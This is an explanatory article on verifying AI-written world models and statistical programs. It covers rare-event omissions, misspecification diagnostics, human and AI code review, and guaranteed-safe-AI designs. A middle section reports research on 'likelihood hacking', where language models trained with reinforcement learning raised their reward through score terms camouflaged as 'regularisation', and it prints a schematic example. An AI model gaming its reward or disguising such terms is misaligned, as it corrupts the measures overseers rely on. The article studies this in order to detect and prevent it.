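Aguilar Martín argues that code can confine a large error to a tiny region, whereas a smooth model can do so only by becoming very steep. Suppose that when the input moves by one unit, neither the model's output nor the true outcome changes by more than L units. The gap between them then changes by at most 2L per unit. If the model is wrong by η at one point, its error must exceed a tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of

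(η − ε) / 2L.

For an error of 4, a tolerance of 0.01 and L = 10, the distance is about 0.2. Shrinking it to 0.002 would require an L of about 1,000. A random test is generally more likely to land in a larger wrong region. A program has no such limit, because a line such as `if x >= 8` can change the prediction abruptly, making it exactly right at 7.999 and badly wrong at 8.

The proof is sound, but it covers only cases where the true dynamics are also smooth, so it does not apply to a system with a real wall. A simple linear model fitted to records without a collision passed the strictest test and missed the wall, just as the programs did. When the records included four collisions among 3,200 steps, the linear model failed the test, because it could not represent a jump and the collisions distorted its predictions elsewhere. A fitted model with a built-in threshold recovered the wall exactly.

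A model needs to be able to represent a sudden change, and some neural networks can. The experiment's only network had eight hidden units, so its results are weak evidence about modern neural predictors. These predictors also can't learn about a wall from records that never include one.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest improvement is to test a program on records that weren't used to write it. Aguilar Martín did this for 1,034 generated programs. Of the 650 that had passed on their original samples, 40 failed when tested on 40 fresh episodes. This check requires twice as many episodes, and the new ones can also miss the event that would expose an error. In the tank example, adding 40 episodes reduces the chance of missing the jam only from 0.77 to 0.60. Three of the four pendulum programs with an invented stop also passed on fresh records.

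Testing the model on states that the planner reaches is more effective. If half of N fresh test episodes come from a competent player and the test finds no errors, then we can be 95 per cent confident that errors occur in at most about 6/N of that player's episodes. Competent play could be generated for Beacon and the chess game because their true rules were known. For a real system, testers need records of skilled operation or have to let the planner act, which may cause the accident that the test was meant to prevent.

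He also tried having the planner reject any plan that crosses the spot where the model failed in the first collision. One collision was enough in all 11 cart and pendulum settings. With the circular patches, the object still got stuck in 7 of 20 episodes at the most distant setting. Because the planner has to fail once before it can learn, the approach suits a cart that can survive a bump but not a tank that must never overflow.

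A third remedy is to search for a counterexample. In Beacon, a search that prioritized the longest games found the error after 17 states. This is easy in Beacon because every unsafe move ends the game and only one path continues. In most games the number of paths grows exponentially, and a search that stops early can miss errors on the paths it hasn't explored.

Searching also helps more with rare states than with rare chance events. The tank often reaches level 2, but the drain rarely jams there. Even if engineers started every trial at level 2, they would need to open the drain about 3,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a jam. That would take about 3,000 steps, instead of the 9,300 steps in 465 ordinary episodes.

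Completing the written specification worked best in both studies. All 20 programs written from the full chess rules passed, and so did all 40 that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote for the cart when the prompt mentioned the wall. However, someone has to know the missing rule to add it. An engineer who has never seen a drain jam would have to think of the possibility without finding an example in the logs.

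A description can also leave room for several reasonable programs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compares world models that five language models wrote for a set of games. Each language model received the same prompt three times for each game, at the setting meant to give the most repeatable output. All 135 programs passed an automated check of their meaning, but only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference program every time. The language models added structure more often than they omitted it. The additions were not always wrong, but in one game they changed which cooperation strategies the planner could choose from.

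## Which errors are statistical, and which come from chasing a score?

A program can include every rule and still misstate a risk if it uses the wrong distribution for something it correctly treats as random. Suppose a water company averages 4 pump faults a week, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 12. A language model might model the weekly count with a Poisson distribution, the textbook choice for counts. But the Poisson has only one parameter, and its variance always equals its mean. The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter, r, and its variance is μ + μ²/r, where μ is the mean. With μ = 4 and r = 2, the variance is 4 + 16/2 = 12, as in the company's records.

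| | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 4 | 12 |
| Chance of a week with no faults | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| Chance of a week with 12 or more | 0.09% | 3.9% |

The two programs can differ by one word of code. Both run, return finite numbers and predict the right average. But a manager who relied on the Poisson program would expect a week with 12 or more faults about once in 21 years, when such weeks happen about twice a year. Statisticians call this misspecification, a mismatch between the form of a model and the process that produced the data.

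### What the standard diagnostics compare

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combine several standard diagnostics into an automatic test for such errors.

A posterior predictive check simulates new records from the fitted program and compares them with the real one. If the company's 50-week record has a variance of 12, the Poisson program fails clearly, because its simulated 50-week records nearly always have a variance below 7. Xu and colleagues compare the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the number of zeros. They flag a program if any real value falls in the top or bottom 1 per cent of the simulated values. The check can miss any error that leaves these summaries roughly right. It can also pass a program whose predictions are too spread out, since a wide enough range covers almost any record.

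Held-out density is the average log probability that the program gives to data not used for fitting. If the negative binomial is correct, the Poisson program scores about 0.40 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower per week. The score means little without a comparison, so Xu and colleagues flag a program that falls more than 0.15 nats below a reference program. Because the score is an average, rare events barely affect it. If the tank program put the chance of a jam at 0.0001 instead of 0.001, it would understate the risk tenfold but lose only about 0.0014 nats per opening of the drain, far less than the 0.15 limit.

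Simulation-based calibration checks whether the software computes the posterior correctly. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes the steps. A researcher draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data with that value and fits the program to the simulated data. She then finds where the drawn value ranks among, say, 99 draws from the resulting posterior. If the computation is correct, each of the 100 possible ranks is equally likely over many repetitions. The Poisson program passes this check because the check doesn't use the real data.

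Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that older versions of this check also missed some errors of computation. For example, if the software ignores the data and returns the prior, the ranks are still uniform. Modrák and colleagues recommend also ranking the draws by the probability each gives to the simulated data. The value that produced the data usually gives them a higher probability than a random draw from the prior does, so these ranks are not uniform and the error shows.

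*AI4BayesCode* (2026) describes a system that used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn descriptions of statistical models into code. Its benchmark has 136 models, each with a script that generates data for which the described model is correct, so it can test whether the code implements the description but not whether the description fits a real system, such as a pump.

Sampler diagnostics also concern computation. An algorithm that approximates a posterior by sampling usually runs several chains, and a statistic called R-hat is close to 1 when the chains agree. Divergences are steps where the sampler's numerical approximation breaks down. An R-hat well above 1 or divergences can occur even when the program is right, because the sampler has failed to explore the posterior.

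None of these diagnostics can distinguish two programs that predict the same data for different reasons. A negative binomial count can arise because the underlying fault rate varies from week to week or because faults come in clusters, with one fault setting off others. The weekly counts have exactly the same distribution in both cases. But if an engineer could stop each first fault from causing more, the cluster program predicts that the average would fall from 4 faults a week to about 2.2, while the varying-rate program predicts no change. A planner needs to know which program is correct, and more weekly counts of the same kind won't show which one is.

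### Two hundred faulty programs

Xu and colleagues built 20 pairs of programs, each with one correct program and one that was faulty but still ran, and generated ten datasets for each pair. The resulting 200 cases cover 14 kinds of misspecification, including the Poisson error above, a missing variable and a bell curve fitted to data with extreme outliers.

| Check | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
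|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| All three of these diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The three, plus held-out comparison with a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
| The three, plus held-out comparison with the best of several standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and held-out comparison with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

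The zero for unit tests follows from their definition. A program passed if it compiled, ran and returned finite samples of the right shape, and all 200 did. A stricter test could compare the variance with the records, but that would be a predictive check.

Simulation-based calibration flagged faulty and correct programs equally often, so it gave no information about misspecification. The combination of three still gives 62 per cent without it. The 88 per cent is an upper bound because it depends on having the correct program, and anyone who had that wouldn't need to test another one. The realistic range is 62 to 78 per cent, though 78 may be optimistic for unusual systems, since many of the faults were choices between standard distributions and the search tried standard models.

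The full set of diagnostics caught 56 per cent of programs that wrongly assumed constant volatility in a time series, but only 26 per cent of those with a faulty formula for turning predictors into a probability or a rate. A programmer could spot the faulty formula in the source code. Xu and colleagues left out some types of model, such as mixtures, because the sampler failed even on the correct program. They say the true rate of false alarms is therefore higher than 2 per cent.

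### Faults that language models introduce themselves

The researchers had planted those faults. To see how often such errors occur naturally, they asked nine language models to write 45 programs each, across nine kinds of task. The task descriptions gave no hint about the right distribution. Depending on the model, 74 to 100 per cent of the programs ran. The share of running programs that were misspecified ranged from 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. All of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs ran, but 24 per cent of them were misspecified.

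These rates depend on the tasks the researchers chose. The language models also seem to have written their programs without seeing the data, which a statistician would look at first. A Poisson model is a reasonable guess for counts you haven't seen. The rates are therefore better evidence of what happens when a program is used after only a unit test than of the models' statistical knowledge.

Xu and colleagues also compared several kinds of feedback given to a language model as it repeatedly revises its program. The table shows the share of faulty programs that the models repaired. Nobody could identify the faults planted in these programs from the code without the data.

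| Feedback | Planted faults (228 attempts) | Models' own faults (98 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| "All checks pass" | 27% | 36% |
| None | 36% | 46% |
| Tests passed, plus a summary of the data | not tested | 46% |
| General checklist for Bayesian modelling | not tested | 63% |
| Review by another language model | not tested | 71% |
| Diagnostics explained in words | 46% | 84% |

A passed unit test made repair less likely. Claude fixed 75 per cent of the planted faults without feedback, but 25 per cent after it learned that all checks had passed. The prompt without feedback also warned that the program might be misspecified and asked for a corrected version, so the experiment compared a warning with the passing result that an ordinary test suite would report.

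Results varied between models more than the pooled figures show. GPT-5.1 fixed 33 per cent of planted faults without feedback and 92 per cent with diagnostics, but GPT-5.5 fixed 83 per cent either way. Two Gemini models fixed more planted faults after a passed test than without feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired all its own faulty programs without feedback but only 71 per cent with diagnostics, which contradicts the paper's claim that diagnostics were best for every capable model. Each model had only about 12 attempts per condition on the planted faults, so the pooled figures are more reliable.

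### A healthy sampler and a poor model

Diagnostics can also guide the search for a program. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) does this with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It checks each statement as the model writes and has the model rewrite any that uses a non-existent distribution, a wrong parameter name or an impossible value such as a negative variance. This raised the share of programs that ran from about 10 per cent to between 45 and 50 per cent.

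The system then runs each program and applies seven checks. If a program passes fewer than five, the language model rewrites the likelihood first and the prior later. The system picks the accepted program with the best leave-one-out score, a held-out density computed by predicting each data point from all the others.

The order matters because a failed sampler can produce an excellent score. On one simulated dataset, a program that Llama 3 8B wrote without this system scored −21.6, better than an expert's program, which scored −26.5. But its R-hat was 4.13 and it had 1,634 divergences, so the score was meaningless. With the system, the same language model averaged −152.3, with an R-hat of 1.00.

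Five of the seven checks concern the sampler, and the other two concern whether the leave-one-out score is reliable and finite. None tests whether the program's simulated data resemble the real data. On 40 years of peregrine falcon records, the programs the system generated with Llama 3 passed all seven checks with an average score of about −173, even though an expert's program had a better score of −112.6. With a different small language model, the system reached −114.3.

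### When the score becomes the target

The methods so far assume that a program's score measures how probable it made the data. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) study what happens when reinforcement learning trains a language model to raise that score. A program can get a higher score by fitting the data better or by outputting numbers that aren't probabilities.

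Let Z(y) be the marginal likelihood that a program reports for a possible dataset y. In an honest program these values add up to 1 over all possible datasets:

Σ Z(y) = 1.

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. Karwowski and colleagues say that a program "likelihood hacks" if the total differs from 1 for any setting of its inputs. The simplest way to raise the total is to double every probability. This schematic program models whether the tank's level rises from level 1:

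```python
for rose in record:
    observe(flip(0.5) == rose)
    score(log(2))             # "regularisation"
```

The `score` statement adds a number directly to the log score, here ln 2 (0.69 nats) for every data point. This raises the reported probability of any ten-step record from 0.5¹⁰ to exactly 1. Since the program reports 1 for all 1,024 possible ten-step records, its "probabilities" add up to 1,024. If an engineer gave the versions with and without this statement equal prior probability and applied Bayes' rule, the inflated one would have a posterior of 99.9 per cent, although the two make identical predictions.

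The trick can also make a worse model outscore a better one. The Poisson program for pump faults scores 0.40 nats per week below the negative binomial, but doubling its probabilities adds 0.69, which puts it 0.29 ahead. Over 50 weeks, it would look about two million times more probable than the correct program.

Testing on new data doesn't reveal the inflation, because the program doubles the probability of new data too. Held-out density, the strongest diagnostic in the tests by Xu and colleagues, works only if the program reports valid densities. A constant factor also cancels out of the posterior, so an inflated program passes predictive checks and simulation-based calibration exactly as often as the same program without the factor.

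Programs can inflate their scores in other ways. A program that looks at an outcome before predicting it can give probability 1 to a rise when the level rose and probability 1 to no rise when it didn't, so the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 2 instead of 1. A program can also observe the same data point twice, which squares that point's probability, or its density if the quantity is continuous. Squaring lowers the score for a coin flip but raises it for a continuous quantity whose density is above 1. Double counting makes the program overconfident for both kinds of data, because it treats ten records as twenty.

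### What appeared in training

Karwowski and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming. Each program had to model three coin flips, and the reward was the program's estimated log marginal likelihood. The researchers used only three flips so that they could add up the values a program assigned to all eight possible results. They flagged a program if the total differed from 1 by more than about 5 per cent.

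The two training runs lasted 29 and 28 steps, with 800 programs requested per step. Every five steps, the researchers checked between five and ten programs. By step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each run was not normalised, meaning its probabilities did not sum to 1. A valid log score for coin flips can't be above zero, but the highest rewards were between 7 and 20 nats, with rewards capped at 20. Every program with a reward above 3 nats contained terms that added directly to its score.

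Some of these terms had labels such as "regularisation" or "smoothness". Genuine regularisation is a standard way to discourage extreme parameter values. One generated term with this label was

−10 × log(|p − 0.5| + 0.000001),

where p is the probability of heads. It looks like a mild preference for fair coins. But p is never more than 0.5 away from 0.5, so the term adds at least 6.9 nats whatever the flips were. Karwowski and colleagues call such labels camouflage. The label need not reflect any intention, since language models have read a great deal of code in which an added term really is regularisation.

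The experiment clearly shows that these programs exist and receive the highest rewards, but it is weaker evidence that training made them more common. Terms that add directly to the score appeared in 4.6 and 3.6 per cent of valid programs, while exploits of any kind appeared in less than 1 per cent of programs from untrained models. However, the seven untrained models did not include Qwen3-4B. The training prompt also listed the relevant PyMC function as allowed, and some high-scoring examples came from the first three training steps.

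A second experiment, on linear regression, had a similar limitation. One of its prompts said that "a compact high-score pattern" can use unnormalised terms. The most striking program added the sum of its squared errors to its score, so worse predictions raised its score. Its reward was about 1,842, compared with an average of −2.86. Training did not reliably make such programs more common, because the model's output narrowed to variations on a few ordinary programs.

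Exploits can matter even without training. If 0.8 per cent of an untrained model's programs inflate their scores, a system that generates 200 programs has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the system then keeps the highest-scoring program, it will tend to select one with an inflated score.

### Three rules that keep the total at 1

Karwowski and colleagues define a small language in which likelihood hacking is impossible. It has three rules:

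- A program must observe each data point exactly once, and can't use it for anything else beforehand. Afterwards it can use the value freely.
- A program can't add arbitrary numbers to its score.
- A program can't add two distributions together, which would give a total of 2. It can mix them with weights that add up to 1.

They prove that every program obeying these rules has a total of exactly 1 for every setting of its inputs. The proof builds up the program piece by piece. With two data points, the program reports q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁). For any fixed y₁, the second factor adds up to 1 over all values of y₂, because it comes from a proper distribution that can't depend on y₂. That leaves q(y₁), which also adds up to 1. The same argument works for any number of data points.

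The theorem makes the score meaningful again. If h is the true distribution of the data and q is the program's distribution, then the program's average score on new data is

E[log q(y)] = E[log h(y)] − KL(h‖q).

The first term on the right is the same for every program. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. A higher average score therefore means a distribution closer to the truth. In the pump example, the Poisson program falls short by 0.40 nats, which is its divergence.

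But the theorem only rules out false scores, and a model can still be wrong. The Poisson program obeys all three rules and still puts the chance of 12 or more faults at 0.09 per cent. A tank program that leaves out the jam also obeys them.

### The cost of the rules

Languages in practical use are more complicated than the one in the proof, so Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers that approximate the rules. SafePyMC examines a PyMC model before inference starts. It rejects terms added to the score, unrestricted custom densities and observations that don't use the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a selected set and accepted one honest program, but one is too few to estimate the rate of false alarms. As described, its three rules don't stop a program from computing a parameter from the outcome it is about to predict, which one generated program did. Python code can also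 change a model at runtime, so no such checker can be complete.

SafeStan works on Stan, a more restricted modelling language, so it can give stronger guarantees. In one training run, the researchers translated 4,550 PyMC programs into Stan and applied a light version of the checker, which penalised eight programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned the forbidden PyMC function. None of 218 programs sampled from that run was flagged as non-normalised. In runs without such a filter, 11 of 961 were flagged. At that rate, we would expect about 2.5 in a sample of 218, so zero could easily be luck.

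The rules also exclude legitimate models. The researchers collected 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, tutorials and public databases, had a language model translate them into the safe subset, and ran both versions to confirm that the results matched. A total of 721 models (62 per cent) needed either no change (315) or only mechanical changes (406). The share ranged from 88 per cent for one statistician's case studies to 49 per cent for a database of reference models.

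The most common obstacle was an improper prior, such as one that treats every real number as equally likely. Such a prior has no finite total, so the model has no well-defined marginal likelihood to compare. Replacing these priors with very wide proper ones and adding a built-in command for mixtures would raise the compatible share to a projected 79.5 per cent.

The remaining models include some that matter for simulating the world, such as hidden Markov models, which track a state that nobody observes directly, and survival models for machines still running or patients still alive when the records ended. Programmers usually add up the probabilities of the possible hidden histories by hand and put the result straight into the score, which the second rule forbids. A safe language for world models would need trusted, built-in versions of these calculations. Even then, the software would often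 have to estimate the marginal likelihood. Karwowski and colleagues warn that a program could raise its score by exploiting errors in that estimate, which their theorem doesn't cover.

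## What does reading the program reveal?

A reviewer can find an omission in a program even when no test has failed. In the tank example, 40 logged episodes have a 77 per cent chance of containing no jam, and a language model that sees only those logs might write this:

```python
def step(level):
    if level == 1:                # drain closed
        return 2 if flip(0.5) else 1
    if level == 2:                # controller opens the drain
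        return 1
    return 3                      # overflow is permanent
```

A reviewer who knows that drains jam can check whether the program accounts for it. Only one line describes what happens after the drain opens, and it always returns level 1. She can therefore tell that the program leaves out jams, even though she has no record of a jam.

She can ask the same kind of question about the original tank program, which does include jams. She might list the hazards she knows about before she opens it.

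| Hazard | What the original program contains |
|---|---|
| The drain jams | A jam with probability 0.001 per opening |
| The drain stays jammed | Nothing, since every jam lasts one step |
| Jams become more common as the drain ages | Nothing, since the probability never changes |
| The sensor misreads the level | Nothing, since the controller always acts on the true level |

These gaps aren't necessarily mistakes. The sensor may be reliable enough for a modeller to ignore, but the reviewer can now ask whether anyone checked its reliability.

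She can also change one rule without changing the others. If she knows that a jammed drain stays jammed until someone repairs it, and that nobody is on site, she can add a variable that records the jam. This change alone raises the chance of an overflow within 1,000 steps from 15 to about 28 per cent, because nearly every jam now leads to an overflow, instead of about half of them.

### Asking a neural network the same questions

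A user can get some of these answers from a neural predictor by querying it. If the network predicts level 1 with near certainty whenever the drain opens, it has not learned about jams. Three queries are enough for the tank. In a larger world, a single line of code can cover millions of states but each query covers only one, so the user has to guess which states to try. The answers can also be ambiguous, because many networks never output a probability of exactly zero. A 0.00001 chance of overflow could mean that the network has learned about a rare fault or has learned nothing.

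Interpretability researchers try to read a network's internals. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen variable, such as the tank's level, from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it runs). An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and check whether the network's predictions change as expected. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations into many features, which people or language models then label from the inputs that activate them. The labels are hypotheses, and the features usually leave some of the network's activity unexplained.

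These tools can find a variable someone is looking for, but they are less reliable for rare hazards. A probe for jams that always output "not jammed" would be right 99.9 per cent of the times the drain opens. Training a useful one requires examples of jams, and the logs in the tank example may contain none. Failing to find a jam feature also doesn't prove that the network lacks one, since it may represent jams in a form the tool can't detect. Researchers have no method that reliably lists every rule a large network has learned. A reader can list every rule in a short program, although this advantage shrinks as the program grows.

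### What the source can hide

Some errors can be found only by comparing the program with data. Xu and colleagues call these errors "code-invisible". The Poisson model of pump faults is an example, because it is a standard way to write what the description asked for, so the code looks correct. A reader of the tank program can see that the jam probability is 0.001, but needs data to tell whether it should be 0.002.

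Reviewers may not think to look at the data when a program's error isn't visible in its code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who checked analyses written by AI. They first checked what the AI had done, and turned to the data once something looked wrong.

Names and comments can mislead too, as with the terms labelled "regularisation" that inflated a program's score. *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an experiment on code review by Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), includes a function called `celsius_to_kelvin` with a comment describing it as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The code adds 273.15, so the name is right and the comment is wrong. When a language model writes both the code and the comments, a comment may describe the rule the model was asked for rather than the one it wrote, or label a number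 "measured" when the model guessed it.

### How long are the programs?

Published programs vary widely in length, even for the same environment. Programs for *Montezuma's Revenge* range from under 100 lines (WorldCoder) to over 4,000 (PoE-World). A short program is easier to read, but it may be short because it leaves rules out.

In a more systematic count, Pan and colleagues found that their system AWM's simplified models of the ARC-AGI-3 games have a median of six object types and ten rules. Simplification also shortened proofs. In the game lp85, proofs that a modified level was unwinnable needed only a third to a half as many intermediate results as before.

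Neither set of figures shows how program length grows with the environment, because the games differ in many ways and the systems write in different styles. But the work of checking a program can grow faster than its number of rules, because two rules that are each correct can still conflict, as when one moves a player left and another stops the player at a wall. Ten rules form 45 pairs and 100 rules form 4,950, although many of those pairs never apply at the same time.

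### How many faults do people find?

The controlled experiments below use ordinary software or data analyses, so they are only indirect evidence about world models.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems across 12 programs, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. Developers who worked without AI found a median of 50 per cent of the problems in a program. They could run the code and its tests, and the programs needed no special knowledge. But most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain rather than wrong, so the figure doesn't show how many false rules a careful reader would miss.

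The reviews took more than half an hour each on average, and the programs averaged about 250 lines. At that pace, reading PoE-World's 4,000 lines once would take more than eight hours.

Reviewers may not be more thorough when they believe an AI wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a language model. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 per cent in complex code, but the lengths of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The researchers didn't count the faults that reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

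The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Of the 32 reviewers, 14 used the prompt, some as a list of requirements to check the code against. This check can reveal a rule that the language model ignored, but not one that the prompt left out, such as the tiebreak in Aguilar Martín's chess experiments.

Missing rules seem especially hard to notice. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in analyses of sales data. The participants read accurate explanations of the code in plain English. They were warned that the AI often makes mistakes, and the best reviewers were offered a bonus. They noticed flawed steps more often than missing ones. When the AI had to explain sudden peaks in sales, most participants did not notice that it had ignored the time of year, although seasonal sales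 are basic knowledge in marketing. None named the variables the AI should have added to predict sales.

Clearer presentation helped participants notice one visible flaw. The AI had to find the best price in a range but tested only one. Five of 10 participants noticed this when the explanation was written in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine noticed it when the explanation listed separate steps. Only four of nine noticed it when the list also suggested alternatives for each step. The groups are small, and the participants couldn't read code. But the result suggests why a reviewer should bring her own list of hazards, since even a clear list of a program's steps doesn't show which steps are missing.

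### Do AI reviewers help?

An AI reviewer can read code that people would skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI found a possible error in one paper's raw code that affected the paper's main data, and an expert said a human reviewer would not have opened that code.

AI reviewers find some kinds of error more reliably than others. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test with one planted bug in each of five functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. For five other bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the bug and the model. A missing jam is more like the bugs in this second group, because the code contains no programming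 error.

Several models can still miss errors when their reviews are combined. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), an automated comparison matched the combined reviews of different models to 56.7 per cent of the planted errors. The models also reported errors that weren't there.

AI reviews can also narrow what people look at. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a review by GPT-4 to start from. On average, these reviews covered 42 per cent of the planted problems. The developers' final reviews covered a median of 50 per cent, the same as without AI, and took no less time. Developers who started from an AI review mostly stayed on the lines it mentioned. Together they commented on 371 different lines, while those who worked without one commented on 484. GPT-4 had missed, for example, a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

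The researchers also gave developers a review listing every planted problem and said an AI had written it. The developers usually kept all of its points. Current models are much better than GPT-4, so their reviews may well help people find more faults. But if people add little to what the AI reports, the result depends mainly on the AI. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has finished. For a world model, a reviewer could list the hazards, then read the program, and only then look at the AI's comments.

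### Has anyone competent read it?

All of this assumes that someone reads the program, which becomes less likely as AI writes more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

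| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. It would be even less informative for a world model, where a missing rule for a rare event may cause no trouble until that event occurs. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

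Evidence on how often people review AI-assisted code in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from AI developers and other large organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. In the projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review.

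AI tools may help people read code faster. In a survey reported in *Level Up!* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. But the results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review.

Even a careful reader may miss errors in a program if they don't know its subject. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), students who didn't know enough about a subject could not detect errors in AI-written code about it. They submitted code that seemed to work, and some errors appeared only when it ran. A programmer who has never worked with drains could read every line of the tank program and find nothing wrong. A maintenance engineer would know about jams but might not read Python. The engineer could list the hazards, the programmer could find the lines that deal with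 each one, and they could check those lines together. If they record the list and the exact version of the program they read, others can see which hazards they considered and whether a coding agent has rewritten the program since.

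## Could a generated program carry a safety guarantee?

Some AI safety researchers want the developers of powerful AI systems to prove by calculation that a system is unlikely to cause harm, to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. The calculation requires a model of how the system's actions affect the world, and a program written by a language model could be that model. The program would have to include every hazard that matters, but tests and reviewers are more likely to miss an omitted hazard than any other kind of error.

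### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

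The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier only has to check what the system's outputs would do in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is too weak, because test results may stop applying when conditions change. For instance, a self-driving car may drive a million test miles safely, but other drivers may later become more aggressive around such cars.

For the tank, the specification could say that the chance of an overflow within 1,000 steps must be below 1 per cent, and the verifier could be a model checker. The checker would compute a risk of 15.3 per cent from the original program and reject the controller. It would compute a risk of zero from the program without the jam and approve the same controller. The definition of guaranteed safe AI excludes the second program, because the definition requires the world model to cover all potential effects relevant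 to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. But the verifier can't check whether a program meets this requirement, because its only information about the tank comes from the program itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
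| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A trained generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it takes specific human-made models seriously enough |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

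A video model would be at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues place probabilistic programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They expect this approach to scale because the AI does most of the work, and the programs to be fairly readable because language models learn from code that people wrote. They say accuracy is likely to be the main difficulty.

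This is the best case for generated programs. Writing a detailed model of a factory or a power grid by hand takes so much work that people rarely do it. A language model could draft one in hours for experts to check. But level 3 requires a full audit, and reviewers in the experiments described earlier missed many planted faults.

A model can be easier to audit if it lists what might happen without giving probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both readably and accurately. The verifier then has to check every possibility on the list. Similarly, a tank program could include only the fact that the drain may jam any time it is opened. Nobody would have to estimate how often it jams, but no controller could pass, because the verifier would have to consider a drain that jams every time.

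### Many programs instead of one

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own, as a safer alternative to AI agents. The system would weigh many theories by their probability instead of accepting one. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the harm from an agent's proposed action and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

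The tank shows why it can help to keep several theories. Suppose an engineer gives the program with the jam a prior weight of 0.1 and the program without it a weight of 0.9. She then logs 258 openings of the drain without a jam. The program without the jam gives this record a probability of 1, and the program with the jam gives it 0.999²⁵⁸, or 0.772. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of the program with the jam is

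0.1 × 0.772 / (0.1 × 0.772 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.079.

This program gives a 15.3 per cent probability of an overflow within 1,000 steps, and the other predicts no overflow. The averaged risk is therefore 0.079 × 15.3, or about 1.2 per cent, which exceeds the 1 per cent limit, so the controller fails. If the engineer had kept only the simpler program because it matched every record, she would have reported a risk of zero.

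The averaged figure depends heavily on the prior, because 258 clean openings provide little evidence about a rare fault. With a prior weight of 0.01 on the jam, the average would be 0.12 per cent and the controller would pass.

### The harm bound

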